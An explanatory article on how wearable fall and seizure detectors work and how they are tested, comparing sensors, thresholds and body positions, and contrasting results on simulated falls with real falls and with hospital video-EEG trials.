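Air pressure rises by about 12 pascals for every metre of descent, so a barometer in the device can show that the wearer is lower than before, however slowly they descended. After the manikin's fall, the pressure reading settled at a higher value.

A barometer may help to distinguish falling from sitting down. *Differentiating Human Falls from Daily Activities Using Machine Learning Methods* reports that, in the researchers' earlier work on simulated falls, most of the falls their algorithm misclassified were labelled as sitting down, so they added a barometer. When someone standing falls to the floor, the waist drops by about 90 centimetres, roughly twice as far as when the person sits down. The father's slide is harder to recognise because it lowers his waist by 45 centimetres, about the same as sitting down from standing, so the algorithm also has to detect that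 he was already sitting.

The pressure differences are also small, about 5 pascals for the slide. Weather can change the pressure by far more than that over a few hours, so an algorithm has to compare readings taken close together. Stairs, lifts and closing doors can change it quickly. With a wrist-worn sensor, lowering an arm can produce the same change as sitting down. *On the Challenges and Potential of Using Barometric Sensors* lists weather, buildings and sensor accuracy among the problems, though it also cites several studies in which a barometer improved fall detection.

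### How a learned classifier works

Engineers write the rules of a threshold algorithm, whereas a learned classifier derives its rules from recordings that people have labelled as falls or ordinary activity. Palmerini and colleagues built such a classifier from 143 real-world falls and 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity, all recorded on the lower back.

Their software moves a window of 27.5 seconds along the recording, one second at a time. It searches a one-second stretch of each window for a peak above 1.4 g and discards the window if there is none. Otherwise it keeps the second before the peak and the 25.5 seconds after it, and reduces them to five numbers:

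- the lowest value of *A* before the peak
- the height of the peak
- how closely the shape around the peak matches the average fall in the training recordings
- how rhythmic the movement is just afterwards, since someone who has fallen is not walking
- how much *A* varies over the following 24.5 seconds

The classifier combines these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the device raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. An event with a weak impact can therefore still count as a fall if the other four numbers are typical of one, whereas a chain of strict rules would reject it.

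The design also makes some errors predictable. Someone who falls and gets straight up again keeps moving, which makes the event look less like a fall. A slow slide that stays below 1.4 g does not trigger the classifier at all. Other devices set this threshold higher. *Wearable Fall Detection System with Real-Time Localization and Notification Capabilities* describes a detector that saves power by starting its classifier only above 2.5 g, although the weakest real fall in Palmerini and colleagues' collection peaked at 1.6 g. Because the 1.4 g design's window extends so far past the impact, its alarm can come no sooner than about 25 seconds afterwards.

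False alarms are hard to avoid because so much ordinary movement passes the first check. In the 180 hours, 20,783 windows of ordinary movement passed it, or about 115 an hour. To give only one false alarm in a 12-hour day, the classifier can misjudge no more than about one in 1,400 of them. Mistakes in the labels make this harder. If a participant fell and didn't report it, the software was trained to treat that fall as normal activity.

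### Movement and muscle signals in a seizure

The stiff (tonic) and jerking (clonic) phases of a tonic-clonic seizure affect sensors differently. *Multimodal wearable EEG, EMG and accelerometry measurements* (Zhang, Swinnen and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 of these seizures, recorded with several sensors at once. In the tonic phase, the muscles were very active but the accelerometer recorded little movement. In the clonic phase, the accelerometer recorded large swings, and the muscle contractions gradually slowed.

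A wrist accelerometer records its clearest evidence of a convulsive seizure only once the jerking starts. In *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* (Onorati, Regalia and colleagues, 2021), a hospital study of a wristband, the alarm came on average 37 seconds after the first visible signs. The wristband's algorithm scores ten-second windows, starting a new one every 2.5 seconds. Three of the researchers held shares in the manufacturer, Empatica.

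Clonic seizures and focal seizures with violent movement can also produce strong movement signals at the wrist. A single myoclonic jerk fills a tiny part of a ten-second window and looks much like any other twitch. Tonic seizures produce only slight movement, while absence seizures and many focal seizures produce almost none. Even a convulsion can be too weak to detect. The only seizure that the wristband missed at its more sensitive setting was a mild one in a child.

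Everyday activities resemble a seizure when they are rhythmic, fast and long enough to fill a window. Zhang and colleagues mention brushing teeth and playing cards. Onorati and colleagues had trained their algorithm to distinguish convulsions from toothbrushing, hand washing, clapping and driving or cycling over rough ground, using recordings of these activities. Dancing, playing video games and excitedly shaking dice were still likely causes of false alarms among the children. No false alarms occurred while the wearers were at rest.

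Muscle sensors respond earlier because their signal is already strong when the body stiffens. Electrodes on the skin, usually over the biceps, pick up the electrical activity that makes a muscle contract (electromyography, or EMG). According to *Seizure Detection Devices*, fast activity of 64 to 265 cycles a second dominates the tonic (stiffening) phase, and slow activity of 2 to 8 cycles a second is strong during the jerking. In several large studies, muscle sensors detected tonic-clonic seizures within about 8 to 15 seconds.

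Tonic seizures also show up in the muscle signal, but with a lower amplitude than the stiff phase of a tonic-clonic seizure, so a threshold suited to tonic-clonic seizures may miss them. An atonic seizure, in which muscles go slack, gives the sensor little to detect. Exercise and other hard physical effort can produce a signal that resembles a seizure. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* lists poor skin contact, a misplaced electrode and seizures with unusual movements as further weaknesses of a single muscle sensor.

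### Sweat and heartbeat

Some seizures hardly move the body but still disturb the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. Sweat glands respond to this system, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. A sensor on the wrist can measure this change, known as electrodermal activity.

Sweating increases more, and for longer, in tonic-clonic seizures than in focal ones. In focal seizures with movement and impaired awareness, the heart speeds up first, then the movement appears, and sweating increases last, so sweat is more useful for confirming a seizure than for giving the first warning. Heat, stress and exercise also cause sweating, and *Devices for Ambulatory Monitoring of Sleep-Associated Disorders in Children with Neurological Diseases* notes that movement or pressure on the sensor can distort the reading. Onorati and colleagues' wristband combines measurements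 of sweat and movement. Brushing teeth moves the wrist rhythmically but seldom makes anyone sweat, whereas an exciting video game may do both, which could explain why games still cause false alarms.

Heart rate rises in about 71% of focal seizures and 64% of generalised ones, which start on both sides of the brain. It rises by an average of 34 beats a minute, usually within the first 30 seconds. A heart-rate sensor can therefore detect seizures that a motion sensor would miss, but climbing stairs or a fright can raise heart rate just as much.

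Wristbands and armbands usually measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which varies as blood pulses through. Movement easily spoils this signal. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which picks up the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the chest, times each beat far more precisely. *Seizure Detection Devices* describes a study in which an ECG showed a racing heart in 62 focal seizures, but a light sensor on the wrist showed it in only 37.

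That precision allows an algorithm to measure how the heart speeds up as well as how fast it beats. The detector in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* plots each of the last 100 intervals between beats against the next. The points form a long, thin cloud if the heart rate changes a lot but smoothly, and a wider one if it fluctuates from beat to beat. The software divides the cloud's length by its width and multiplies the result by how steeply the heart rate is changing. It also calculates a second version that gives length more weight, and sounds an alarm when either version exceeds the wearer's threshold. That threshold is 105% of the highest value reached in the first 24 hours, excluding any seizures.

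The method suits only people whose seizures raise their heart rate by more than 50 beats a minute. In the study, 17 of the 36 patients who had seizures met this condition. In the other 19, the method caught only 16% of seizures. Of the 90 false alarms among the 17 suitable patients, 20 came when they stood up, sat down or otherwise moved, 17 as they fell asleep or woke, and 16 in or on the way to the bathroom. A personal threshold also depends on what the wearer did while the device was setting it. Two of the four patients with the most false alarms had not done an optional exercise-bike test on the first day, so their thresholds may have been too low.

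### EEG behind the ear

An EEG can in principle detect seizures that have no outward sign, because it records the brain's activity. A full set of scalp electrodes is impractical at home, so some devices use only a few behind the ears. These devices suit absence seizures, which involve both sides of the brain, and focal seizures from the temporal lobe, which is nearby. They can miss a focal seizure that stays in a more distant part of the brain. Chewing, talking and loose electrodes disturb the signal.

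In a tonic-clonic seizure, muscle activity largely obscures the brain signal in an EEG. Zhang and colleagues think their EEG algorithm mainly responded to the scalp muscles, which were a better place to detect the seizure than the shoulder muscle. So the EEG's good results with tonic-clonic seizures are weak evidence of how well it would detect seizures with less muscle activity.

### "Either signal" and "both signals"

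A device with two sensors needs a rule for combining their signals. An "either" rule triggers the alarm when at least one signal passes its threshold, and a "both" rule triggers it only when the two do so together. Suppose one signal detects 95% of seizures, the other detects 90%, and their misses are unrelated. The "either" rule misses a seizure only if both signals miss it, which happens 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.10), so its sensitivity is 99.5%. The "both" rule detects only 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). The "either" rule also produces more false alarms, nearly the sum of the two signals' false alarms, while the "both" rule produces only those that coincide.

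Zhang and colleagues used something close to a "both" rule. Their software classified 20 overlapping two-second windows in each signal, and an alarm needed 36 of the 40 results to be positive, which allowed for some brief interference. The muscle sensor on the shoulder alone gave 31 false alarms a day, and the accelerometer on the upper back alone gave 14. Together they gave 0.8 a day, but sensitivity fell from over 95% for each signal to 89%.

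Combining sensors helps less if the same things trigger false alarms in both. If the two sensors' false alarms had lasted about 20 seconds each and occurred independently, they would have overlapped about 0.2 times a day (31 × 14 × 40 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds). The actual rate was four times that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the false alarms tend to coincide because both sensors respond to body movement. Pairing the muscle sensor with the EEG worked better, leaving 0.4 false alarms a day and keeping sensitivity at 98%.

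NightWatch, an armband for use at night, has separate algorithms for movement and heart rate, and either can trigger an alarm. This helps it catch seizures that affect only one of the two, but it also produces the false alarms of both. Some of its algorithms therefore work only when the wearer is in a "rest state". *Performance of the NightWatch seizure detection device on the leg* (Krom, Lemmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor must have a good pulse signal and have stayed still, at less than 45 degrees from horizontal, for at least two minutes. In children, requiring a horizontal position cut false alarms from 0.2 to 0.08 an hour and barely changed sensitivity. But some people sit up as a seizure begins, which can block the alarm.

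The wearer can also supply the second signal. When the ECG detector sounded during the day, a phone app displayed a simple sum and a memory task. Patients or caregivers used the app after 62 alarms, and it cancelled all 47 false ones and confirmed all 15 seizures. The researchers silenced the app at night to avoid waking anyone, and did not use it with children under ten or people with intellectual disabilities.

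### The threshold as a curve

A detector's threshold determines both its sensitivity and its false alarm rate. Plotting sensitivity against false alarms per day for every possible threshold produces a curve. A strict threshold is a point at the lower left, with few false alarms and many missed events. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, steeply at first and then along an almost flat stretch where each extra detection brings more and more false alarms.

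Palmerini and colleagues report results for their best fall classifier at five settings. The strictest gives about 0.7 false alarms over a 12-hour day and catches 54% of falls. A setting that gives about 7 false alarms a day catches 81%, and one that gives about 33 catches 94%. Doubling the false alarms from there, to about 67 a day, raises the share to 95%, or only two more of the 143 falls.

A stricter threshold can prevent many false alarms while missing few additional seizures. Onorati and colleagues tested two thresholds on their wristband data. The stricter one caught 63 of 66 seizures instead of 65 and gave 68% fewer false alarms. It also sounded slightly later, because stronger evidence takes time to build up. During rest, neither threshold gave false alarms, so the stricter one offered no advantage, and it detected seizures about five seconds later.

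Adjusting the threshold can't make up for a poor signal. Some implanted nerve stimulators treat a jump in heart rate as a sign of a seizure. When set to respond to a 20% rise, they detect about half of seizures, with 7 to 9 false detections an hour. At 60%, false detections fall to about one every two hours, but the devices detect only around one seizure in ten. No setting between these would make a useful bedside alarm. Detecting more seizures without adding false detections takes a different signal or a better algorithm.

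### Where the device sits on the body

A wrist sensor is convenient, but hands move all day and their movement gives little information about posture. A sensor on the waist or lower back can detect whether the trunk is upright, provided the person keeps wearing a belt or a plaster, including at night. Sweat and pulse sensors need steady contact with the skin, while muscle, ECG and EEG sensors usually need adhesive electrodes in the right place.

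Adhesive electrodes are hard to wear for long. In the ECG study, 14 of 101 patients had the chest patch removed early because it irritated their skin. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out 21 of the 48 people who had tonic-clonic seizures because at least one signal was missing after a loose electrode, a flat battery or a failed upload. Their recorders needed charging every 24 hours.

The same kind of sensor can have different rates of missed events and false alarms depending on where it is worn. *Automatic Computer-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures* reviews studies of muscle sensors in which one on the shoulder detected every tonic-clonic seizure and gave one false alarm a day, while one on the shin detected 57% and gave one false alarm in 12 days.

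Krom and colleagues asked ten NightWatch users to wear a second sensor on the lower leg, where it might be more comfortable and harder to tamper with. The leg sensor responded to only 21 of the 32 seizures that the arm sensor had detected. One participant accounted for eight of the 11 misses. The leg sensor was in its rest state for all 11, so posture did not cause the misses. For nine of the missed seizures, the arm alarm had come from the algorithm for vibrating movements, which the manufacturer designed for the upper arm.

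The leg sensor also did not go off during 75 of the arm sensor's 83 false alarms. Requiring both sensors to go off would therefore have removed 90% of those false alarms, but it would also have lost a third of the seizures. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would have added 64 alarms from the leg sensor alone, and nobody could check whether any of those were real seizures. One participant's leg sensor lost its connection 45 times in eight nights, probably because she moved a lot in her sleep and often lay on it.

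## Testing fall detectors: simulated falls and real falls

Most published results for wearable fall detectors come from simulated falls. Bagalà and colleagues were the first to compare a range of published algorithms on real falls. According to Broadley and colleagues, the thirteen algorithms had an average sensitivity of 91% in their original tests, which mostly used simulated falls. Their average on 29 real falls was 57%.

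Most of the 29 falls came from people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that severely impairs balance, so the researchers could collect many falls from short recordings. They ran each algorithm on the minute around each fall, and then on 24-hour recordings from three of the patients. The algorithms produced between 3 and 85 false alarms in the 24 hours, depending on the algorithm and the patient.

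Bagalà and colleagues had fitted the thresholds of two algorithms to the 29 real falls used in the test. Of the other eleven algorithms, the best caught 24 of the falls (83%) and gave about five false alarms a day. In its original test, it had caught all 240 simulated falls and given 0.6 false alarms a day. The worst caught 14% of the real falls, although its accuracy was 96%. Sensitivity tended to drop as algorithms became more complex, because researchers had set the extra thresholds using simulated falls.

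The patients were 66 years old on average, younger than most people who need a fall detector, and more than half of their falls were backward, so the 57% figure may not apply to other groups. But later studies of people in their eighties also found that detectors did much worse in daily life than in the laboratory.

### Why simulated falls mislead

A laboratory volunteer falls on purpose and trusts the mat to cushion the landing. Someone who trips in the kitchen tries to stay upright by taking a quick step, grabbing the table or putting out a hand. Broadley and colleagues argue that volunteers probably suppress these reflexes, which changes how they move. Attempts to recover can slow a real fall or break it into stages, so the sensor may not record one clear drop followed by one hard impact. Bagalà and colleagues found that in real falls, people were often moving more slowly just before impact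 than the algorithms required to detect a fall.

Real falls also vary more than simulated ones. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier comparison of backward falls, in which acceleration varied substantially more among older people's real falls than among young adults' simulated falls. The researchers who made that comparison attributed the difference partly to attempts to regain balance or avoid injury.

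The mat used in simulated falls softens the landing, so a volunteer may land less hard than an older person who falls straight onto a tiled floor, but still harder than someone who slides down a wall. An impact threshold set using falls onto mats can therefore be too low for some real falls and too high for others.

Laboratory tests can also underestimate false alarms, partly because fit volunteers sit down under control, whereas a frail person may drop into the chair. Aziz and colleagues' detector gave no false alarms when five young adults wore it for about 29 hours of ordinary life, but gave 36 in about 386 hours with older people. This is only weak evidence of a difference between the age groups, because even at the older people's rate, the chance of no false alarms in 29 hours would be about 7%. A script of everyday movements also leaves out things people do with the device, such as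 dropping it or putting it down on a table.

Simulated falls can still be useful for training a detector if they resemble older people's falls. Aziz and colleagues asked ten young adults to perform seven kinds of fall, chosen because they are common in long-term care. The volunteers also performed five kinds of near-fall and eight everyday activities. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a type of learned classifier, on only these recordings, and it detected 8 of 10 real falls by older people. That is about as good as the best algorithm in the earlier comparison, though ten falls are too few to show which is better.

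### What happened when people wore the devices

In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*, Chaudhuri (2015) had 18 residents of independent and assisted living communities in Washington State use a working prototype for up to four months. The residents, whose average age was 86, wore the device on a belt clip or a cord around the neck. When it detected a fall, it called the front desk of their building.

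The device gave 84 alarms, of which 83 were false, although the dissertation's abstract counts 84 false alarms and one true one. The true alarm came when a woman fell backwards at a theatre and hit her head. The device called the front desk, but she was unconscious and could not speak. The device missed the three other falls that participants had while wearing it. One person fell lightly into somebody's lap, one went down with a collapsing chair, and one caught her bathrobe in a recliner as she stood up.

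The device detected one of the four falls that happened while people were wearing it. According to Palmerini and colleagues, the manufacturer had reported a sensitivity of about 94%, based on simulated falls by 59 people.

Participants fell another eight times when they were not wearing the device. Four of these falls happened at night or early in the morning, while the device was charging. In those four cases, participants were following Chaudhuri's instructions to wear it during waking hours and charge it at night. Even a perfect detector, worn at the same times, would have detected only 4 of the 12 falls.

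Of the false alarms, 35 occurred during normal activities such as sitting or cleaning, and 23 when the wearer dropped the device or put it down. Ten of the 18 participants left the study early, and false alarms were a common reason, even though they occurred only about once every 13 days of recorded use. The people who left had false alarms slightly more often than those who stayed, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

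A larger trial in a Boston nursing home also found low sensitivity. Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, asked 62 residents who had fallen in the previous year to wear a pendant continuously for six months. Staff recorded 89 falls, and the pendant detected 17 of them (19%). Of its 128 alarms, 111 (87%) were false. It detected no falls in 23 of the 37 residents who fell.

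The pendant detected falls by a rapid change in position, but staff counted as a fall any unexpected event in which they found a resident on the floor. Some misses may therefore have been slow slides, and some false alarms may have been real falls after which the resident got up before anyone came. The researchers accepted an alarm as true if it came within eight hours of the reported fall, which allows for late or inaccurate reports but could also match an alarm to a fall that didn't cause it.

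The pendant had low sensitivity but gave very few false alarms. Over the 9,300 days of monitoring that Broadley and colleagues reported, it averaged one false alarm per resident every 84 days. The prototype in *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, by Kangas and colleagues, had much higher sensitivity but gave far more false alarms. Sixteen older people wore it for a total of 15,500 hours. It detected 12 of their 15 falls and gave 0.049 false alarms an hour, or more than one for every 24 hours of wear. A later change to the analysis halved that rate. A stricter threshold might explain part of the difference between the two devices, but they also used different algorithms and were worn by different people.

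The algorithm from the Kangas prototype did not repeat its good result on another set of real falls. When Palmerini and colleagues tested it on their own recordings, it detected only 30% of the falls and gave 0.82 false alarms an hour. The people and sensors were different, and the team had to reproduce the algorithm, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Testing on real falls is much better than testing on simulated ones, but one good result is not enough to show that a detector will work for other people.

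### Knowing when a fall has happened

The reference standard in tests on real falls is often weak. Staff reports leave out falls that nobody saw or that residents didn't mention, and people with memory problems may not report their own falls reliably. Reported times can also be wrong, since someone who finds a resident on the floor will help them before checking the time. Even so, ten of the 18 studies in Broadley and colleagues' review that analysed stored data did not explain how the researchers had identified the falls.

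Collecting a more reliable record takes a lot of work. In the care-home part of the study by Aziz and colleagues, a researcher stayed in the building from morning until night, checking on the resident every 30 minutes and writing down what the resident was doing. Cameras in the common areas filmed any fall there. The 214 hours of recording included only one fall.

Falls that the sensor did not record can also be left out of the results. Scheurer and colleagues, who tested the sensor stuck to the torso with a plaster, calculated their 80% sensitivity from the 20 falls that the sensor recorded in the second phase of their study, but the event log for that phase listed 23. If the three unrecorded falls count as misses, the sensor detected 16 of 23, or 70%. The lower figure is more useful to a family because it includes the times when the sensor was not working or not being worn.

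### How much can ten falls show?

Three of these detectors had a sensitivity of 80%. The support vector machine detected 8 of 10 falls, the Kangas prototype 12 of 15 and the plaster sensor 16 of 20. With so few falls, none of these estimates is precise. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with a result. The last row of the table is an invented example that shows the precision a larger test could achieve.

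| Falls caught | Sensitivity in the test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The lower limit for 8 of 10 is 44% because a detector that catches 44% of all falls has only a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more out of ten. The upper limit is 97% because a detector that catches 97% of all falls has only about a 2.5% chance of catching eight or fewer. So the support vector machine could catch nearly all falls or miss more than half of them.

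Even if a detector catches 10 out of 10 falls, the confidence interval for its sensitivity goes down to 69%. But a few falls can be enough to cast serious doubt on a claim of very high sensitivity. Chaudhuri's device caught one of four falls, which gives an interval from about 1% to 81% and excludes the manufacturer's figure of 94%. If the device really caught 94% of falls like these, the chance of it catching no more than one of four would be less than one in a thousand.

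These calculations assume that falls are independent. But the same person often falls in similar ways, so ten falls by one person provide less information than ten falls by ten people. Both falls that the support vector machine missed came from the same patient. In Palmerini and colleagues' collection, 40 people contributed 143 falls, and one of them had 23. A test report should therefore give the number of people who fell as well as the number of falls.

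False alarm rates are uncertain for the same reason. When a test records no false alarms, dividing three by the monitored time gives a rough upper limit for the true rate. For the five young adults who wore the support vector machine's sensors for about 29 hours, the limit is 3 ÷ 29, or about 0.1 false alarms an hour, which is two or three a day.

Recording 100 falls is realistic if the participants fall often. The care-home residents who wore the plaster sensor each fell about 14 times a year, so 20 such residents would have about 100 falls in a little over four months. But the result would apply best to people like them, and not to a healthier person who falls once every few years.

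### Training on real falls

The plaster sensor first used an algorithm that Scheurer and colleagues had developed from young volunteers' simulated falls. In the first phase of their study, the algorithm detected only 3 of the 11 falls the sensor recorded (27%). The researchers used those recordings to build a second version, which used 15 features of the signal instead of three and had wider thresholds to cover all the falls in the training data. In the second phase, this version detected 16 of 20 falls, and false alarms dropped from 0.43 to 0.17 per person per week.

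The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006), but using real falls may not account for all of it. The new version also switched itself off when its temperature dropped to 27 °C or below, which prevented false alarms when nobody was wearing the sensor. Nine people also took part in both phases, so the algorithm had already learned from some of the people it was tested on, and it might do less well with people it had not learned from.

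One care home can't supply enough falls to train most learned classifiers, so researchers have pooled their recordings. The main collection comes from FARSEEING, a European Union project that began in 2012. By 2018 it had recorded more than 300 falls, available to other researchers on request. The participants included people with Parkinson's disease and patients in geriatric rehabilitation. Experts located each fall by comparing the person's report with the sensor signal. Broadley and colleagues warn that this could bias the collection, because experts may reject a real fall if its signal doesn't look like a fall. Detectors would then face an easier test than daily life.

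Palmerini and colleagues took their 143 falls from this collection. They split the data by person, so that nobody's data was used for both training and testing. Their best classifier detected 81% of the falls, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 87%. When they replaced its five features with more conventional ones, such as average and maximum acceleration, the same type of classifier detected 84% but gave almost three times as many false alarms. The best classifier still gave 0.56 false alarms an hour, which the researchers considered too many for a product.

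In *Watch Your Step*, Aderinola, Palmerini and colleagues (2025) reported a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 84% on FARSEEING recordings. Their classifier gives each ten-second stretch of movement a probability of being a fall. They counted a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors in the training data, which was 0.40 instead of the usual 0.50. When they tested the classifier on nine people whose data they had set aside, it missed two of the 21 falls at 0.50. At 0.40 it missed none but raised one more false alarm.

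Aderinola and colleagues tested their detector more realistically than many earlier studies had. They ran it through each recording second by second, without marking where the fall was. Some earlier researchers had given the classifier only the segment containing the fall, which isn't possible in daily use because no one knows in advance when a fall will happen.

But each recording was only 20 minutes long and contained exactly one fall, so the whole test covered seven hours. A positive predictive value of 84% with 21 true alarms implies about four false ones, or 0.57 an hour, which is almost the same rate as Palmerini and colleagues' classifier had in 2020. With only four false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 an hour. It might also be lower over a full day, because people are probably more active in the minutes around a fall than when they are watching television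 or asleep.

The test's positive predictive value of 84% depends on there being three falls an hour, and it would be much lower in ordinary use. At 0.57 false alarms an hour, a woman who falls twice a year and wears the detector for 12 hours a day would get about 2,500 false alarms a year. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be for a real fall.

The scoring also counted alarms up to 30 seconds before the impact as correct, so an alarm set off by some other movement just before the fall could have counted as a detection. The classifier caught all 21 falls, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 84%.

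Progress is slow partly because new real falls are hard to collect. The 2025 study used 145 falls from 41 people, almost the same numbers as the 2020 study. *Real-world falls collected with a wearable multi-sensor and multi-domain setup*, by Palmerini, Di Florio and colleagues, describes an ongoing project in Bologna that is recording people over 65 for a week each, with one sensor on the lower back and another on the wrist. The researchers have reported three falls so far, each from a different person, and believe these are the first real falls recorded at both positions. Such recordings could eventually show how much information a wrist device loses compared with one on the back.

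Researchers still publish impressive results from simulated falls. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, lists a 2025 prototype that reached 100% accuracy in a test where seven participants performed 35 simulated falls and 70 other actions, such as sitting, lying down and jumping.

### Comparing one test with another

Broadley and colleagues recommend evaluating detectors by sensitivity, positive predictive value and the F-measure, which combines the two. They prefer positive predictive value to the false alarm rate because it is less affected by how long people wear the device. If someone wears a detector for only half the day, true and false alarms should both drop by about half, so their ratio stays the same. Palmerini and colleagues agree with these measures but want researchers to report the false alarm rate as well.

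The table shows why the false alarm rate is also necessary. Figures not given in the original papers were calculated from the published counts. The false alarm rate for the nursing-home pendant assumes that residents wore it day and night.

| Test on real falls | Falls caught | False alarms per 100 monitored hours | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aderinola and colleagues | 21 of 21 | 57 | 0.91 |
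| Scheurer and colleagues, second version | 16 of 20 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Palmerini and colleagues, best classifier | 116 of 143 | 56 | 0.65 |
| Bagalà and colleagues, best algorithm | 24 of 29 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 9 | 0.30 |
| Lipsitz and colleagues | 17 of 89 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* | 12 of 15 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Chaudhuri | 1 of 4 | Unknown | 0.02 |

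The Kangas prototype gave less than a tenth as many false alarms per hour as the 2025 classifier, but its F-measure was far lower, at 0.03 against 0.91. It scored badly because its test included long periods without falls, with only 15 falls in 15,500 hours, compared with 21 in seven hours for the 2025 classifier. If the 2025 classifier had monitored people for 15,500 hours at the false alarm rate from its own test and caught all 15 falls, its F-measure would have been about 0.003.

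The F-measure is therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same recordings. However, it is calculated partly from the positive predictive value and, like that value, can be very misleading when tests differ in how often people fall. Sensitivity and false alarms per monitored hour are safer for comparing devices from different tests.

Even false alarm rates depend on who is wearing the detector. In Palmerini and colleagues' recordings of ordinary activity, all of the same length, the number of movements strong enough for the classifier to examine ranged from 3 to 8,503 per person. A detector has few chances to raise a false alarm when its wearer sits all day. This may partly explain the plaster sensor's very low rate, since all its wearers were at high risk of falling and more than half had dementia. The same sensor might raise many more false alarms when worn by an active person living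 at home.

A test report needs to describe its participants. The FARSEEING researchers agreed on a minimum description that includes age, sex, height, weight, previous falls and walking aids, and tests of mobility, thinking and eyesight. None of the 22 studies that Broadley and colleagues reviewed provided all of this. A report also needs to give the raw numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses, the hours of wear, and the number of falls while the device was off.

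### Smartwatches

Many older people are more likely to own a smartwatch than a dedicated fall detector, but there seem to be no independent tests of consumer smartwatches on older people's real falls. The University of New South Wales states that the sensitivity and specificity of most health applications built into smartwatches, such as fall detection, have not been scientifically tested.

UNSW helped to test one such app, My Medic Watch. In *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls*, Brew, Faux and Blanchard (2022) had 22 healthy adults fall forwards, backwards and sideways while wearing smartwatches, and also tested near-falls. An assessor who did not know the app's results reviewed video of the tests for comparison. According to MedBound Times, the app had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 99%.

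The video and the blinded assessor make this a better test than many laboratory studies, but it has the usual problems of simulated falls. The app missed almost a quarter of the simulated falls. UNSW describes the test as independent, although the paper lists My Medic Watch among the authors' affiliations. As in any scripted test, the specificity can't be converted into false alarms per day.

A watch's fall detection may not be regulated as a medical device. In the United States and the European Union, this depends largely on what the manufacturer says the function is for, and one watch can have both regulated and unregulated functions. Clearance for detecting an irregular heartbeat, for example, does not cover fall detection. Buyers can check for fall detection in the manufacturer's statement of intended use and in the regulator's database. If it is listed, it also matters whether the evidence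 came from older people's real falls or from volunteers' simulated falls onto mats.

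## Testing seizure detectors in hospital

Epilepsy monitoring units record patients' seizures on continuous video-EEG, usually to establish what kind of seizures a patient has or whether surgery might help. If patients also wear a detector during their stay, researchers can test it on real seizures instead of simulated ones, and compare its alarms with a much better record than any fall study has. In these trials, the better wearables catch more than nine in ten tonic-clonic seizures but do much worse on focal seizures. Detection is also easier on a ward than at home.

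### How the trials work

Strict trials fix the algorithm in advance, as phase 3 requires, and exclude anyone whose recordings the developers used to train it. Ward staff synchronise the device with the video-EEG, and neurologists later mark the seizures on the video-EEG without seeing the device's data. In the wristband trial by Onorati and colleagues, three neurologists did this independently, and a seizure counted if at least two agreed.

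The researchers then match alarms to seizures, and their matching rules affect the result. Onorati and colleagues counted an alarm as true only if it came between the first and last visible signs of a seizure. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* also counted alarms up to a minute before or after the seizure as true, and treated all alarms within five minutes as one. Without the five-minute rule, the detector would have had 102 false alarms instead of 90.

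Exclusions can matter even more. Onorati and colleagues recorded 304 patients but analysed only 152. They excluded most of the others for wearing the sensor just above the ankle, because the US regulator wanted results for a single position. Some had worn it there because a wristband distressed them or didn't fit, so the results describe people who can tolerate a wristband.

The same paper cites a trial of a muscle sensor that detected 35 of 46 tonic-clonic seizures. When the researchers counted only seizures recorded with the sensor correctly placed over the biceps, it had detected all 29, which implies that it detected only 6 of the other 17. The higher detection rate therefore depends on correct placement, which is up to the family at home.

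Many trials also leave out the last steps of an alarm, which are delivering the alert and having someone respond. Onorati and colleagues simulated live use by running their algorithm on stored recordings, so a lost phone connection could not cause a missed alert and nobody had to respond.

### The average of 31 studies

The broadest summary is a June 2026 meta-analysis by Mohamed and colleagues, who pooled 31 studies that tested detection of tonic-clonic seizures against video-EEG as the reference standard. The studies covered 2,128 patients, only 567 of whom had a seizure during the 112,542 hours of monitoring. The pooled sensitivity was 89.9% (95% confidence interval 85.0% to 93.9%), and the pooled false alarm rate was 1.43 per 24 hours. Wrist devices caught a slightly higher share of seizures than devices worn elsewhere on the skin (90.3% against 88.1%) but gave about twice as many false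 alarms (1.7 a day against 0.8).

The pooled false alarm rate is a poor guide to any particular device. *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.6%. Individual studies reported from 0.02 to 53 false alarms a day. Both extremes come from muscle sensors, so the type of sensor doesn't explain the gap. The highest rate comes from a study of tonic seizures, which are harder to detect and don't belong in an average for tonic-clonic ones. The median of the 31 rates is 0.72 a day, half the pooled figure, because five studies with rates between 7 and 53 pull the average up.

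Some of the variation comes from what researchers counted. Mohamed and colleagues note that some studies calculated the rate over the whole stay, while others left out sleep, noisy stretches of signal or time when the patient wasn't wearing the device. Some older studies tested an algorithm partly on the recordings used to train it. Five of the 31 studies have the same first author, and Mohamed and colleagues could not rule out that some patients appear in more than one study.

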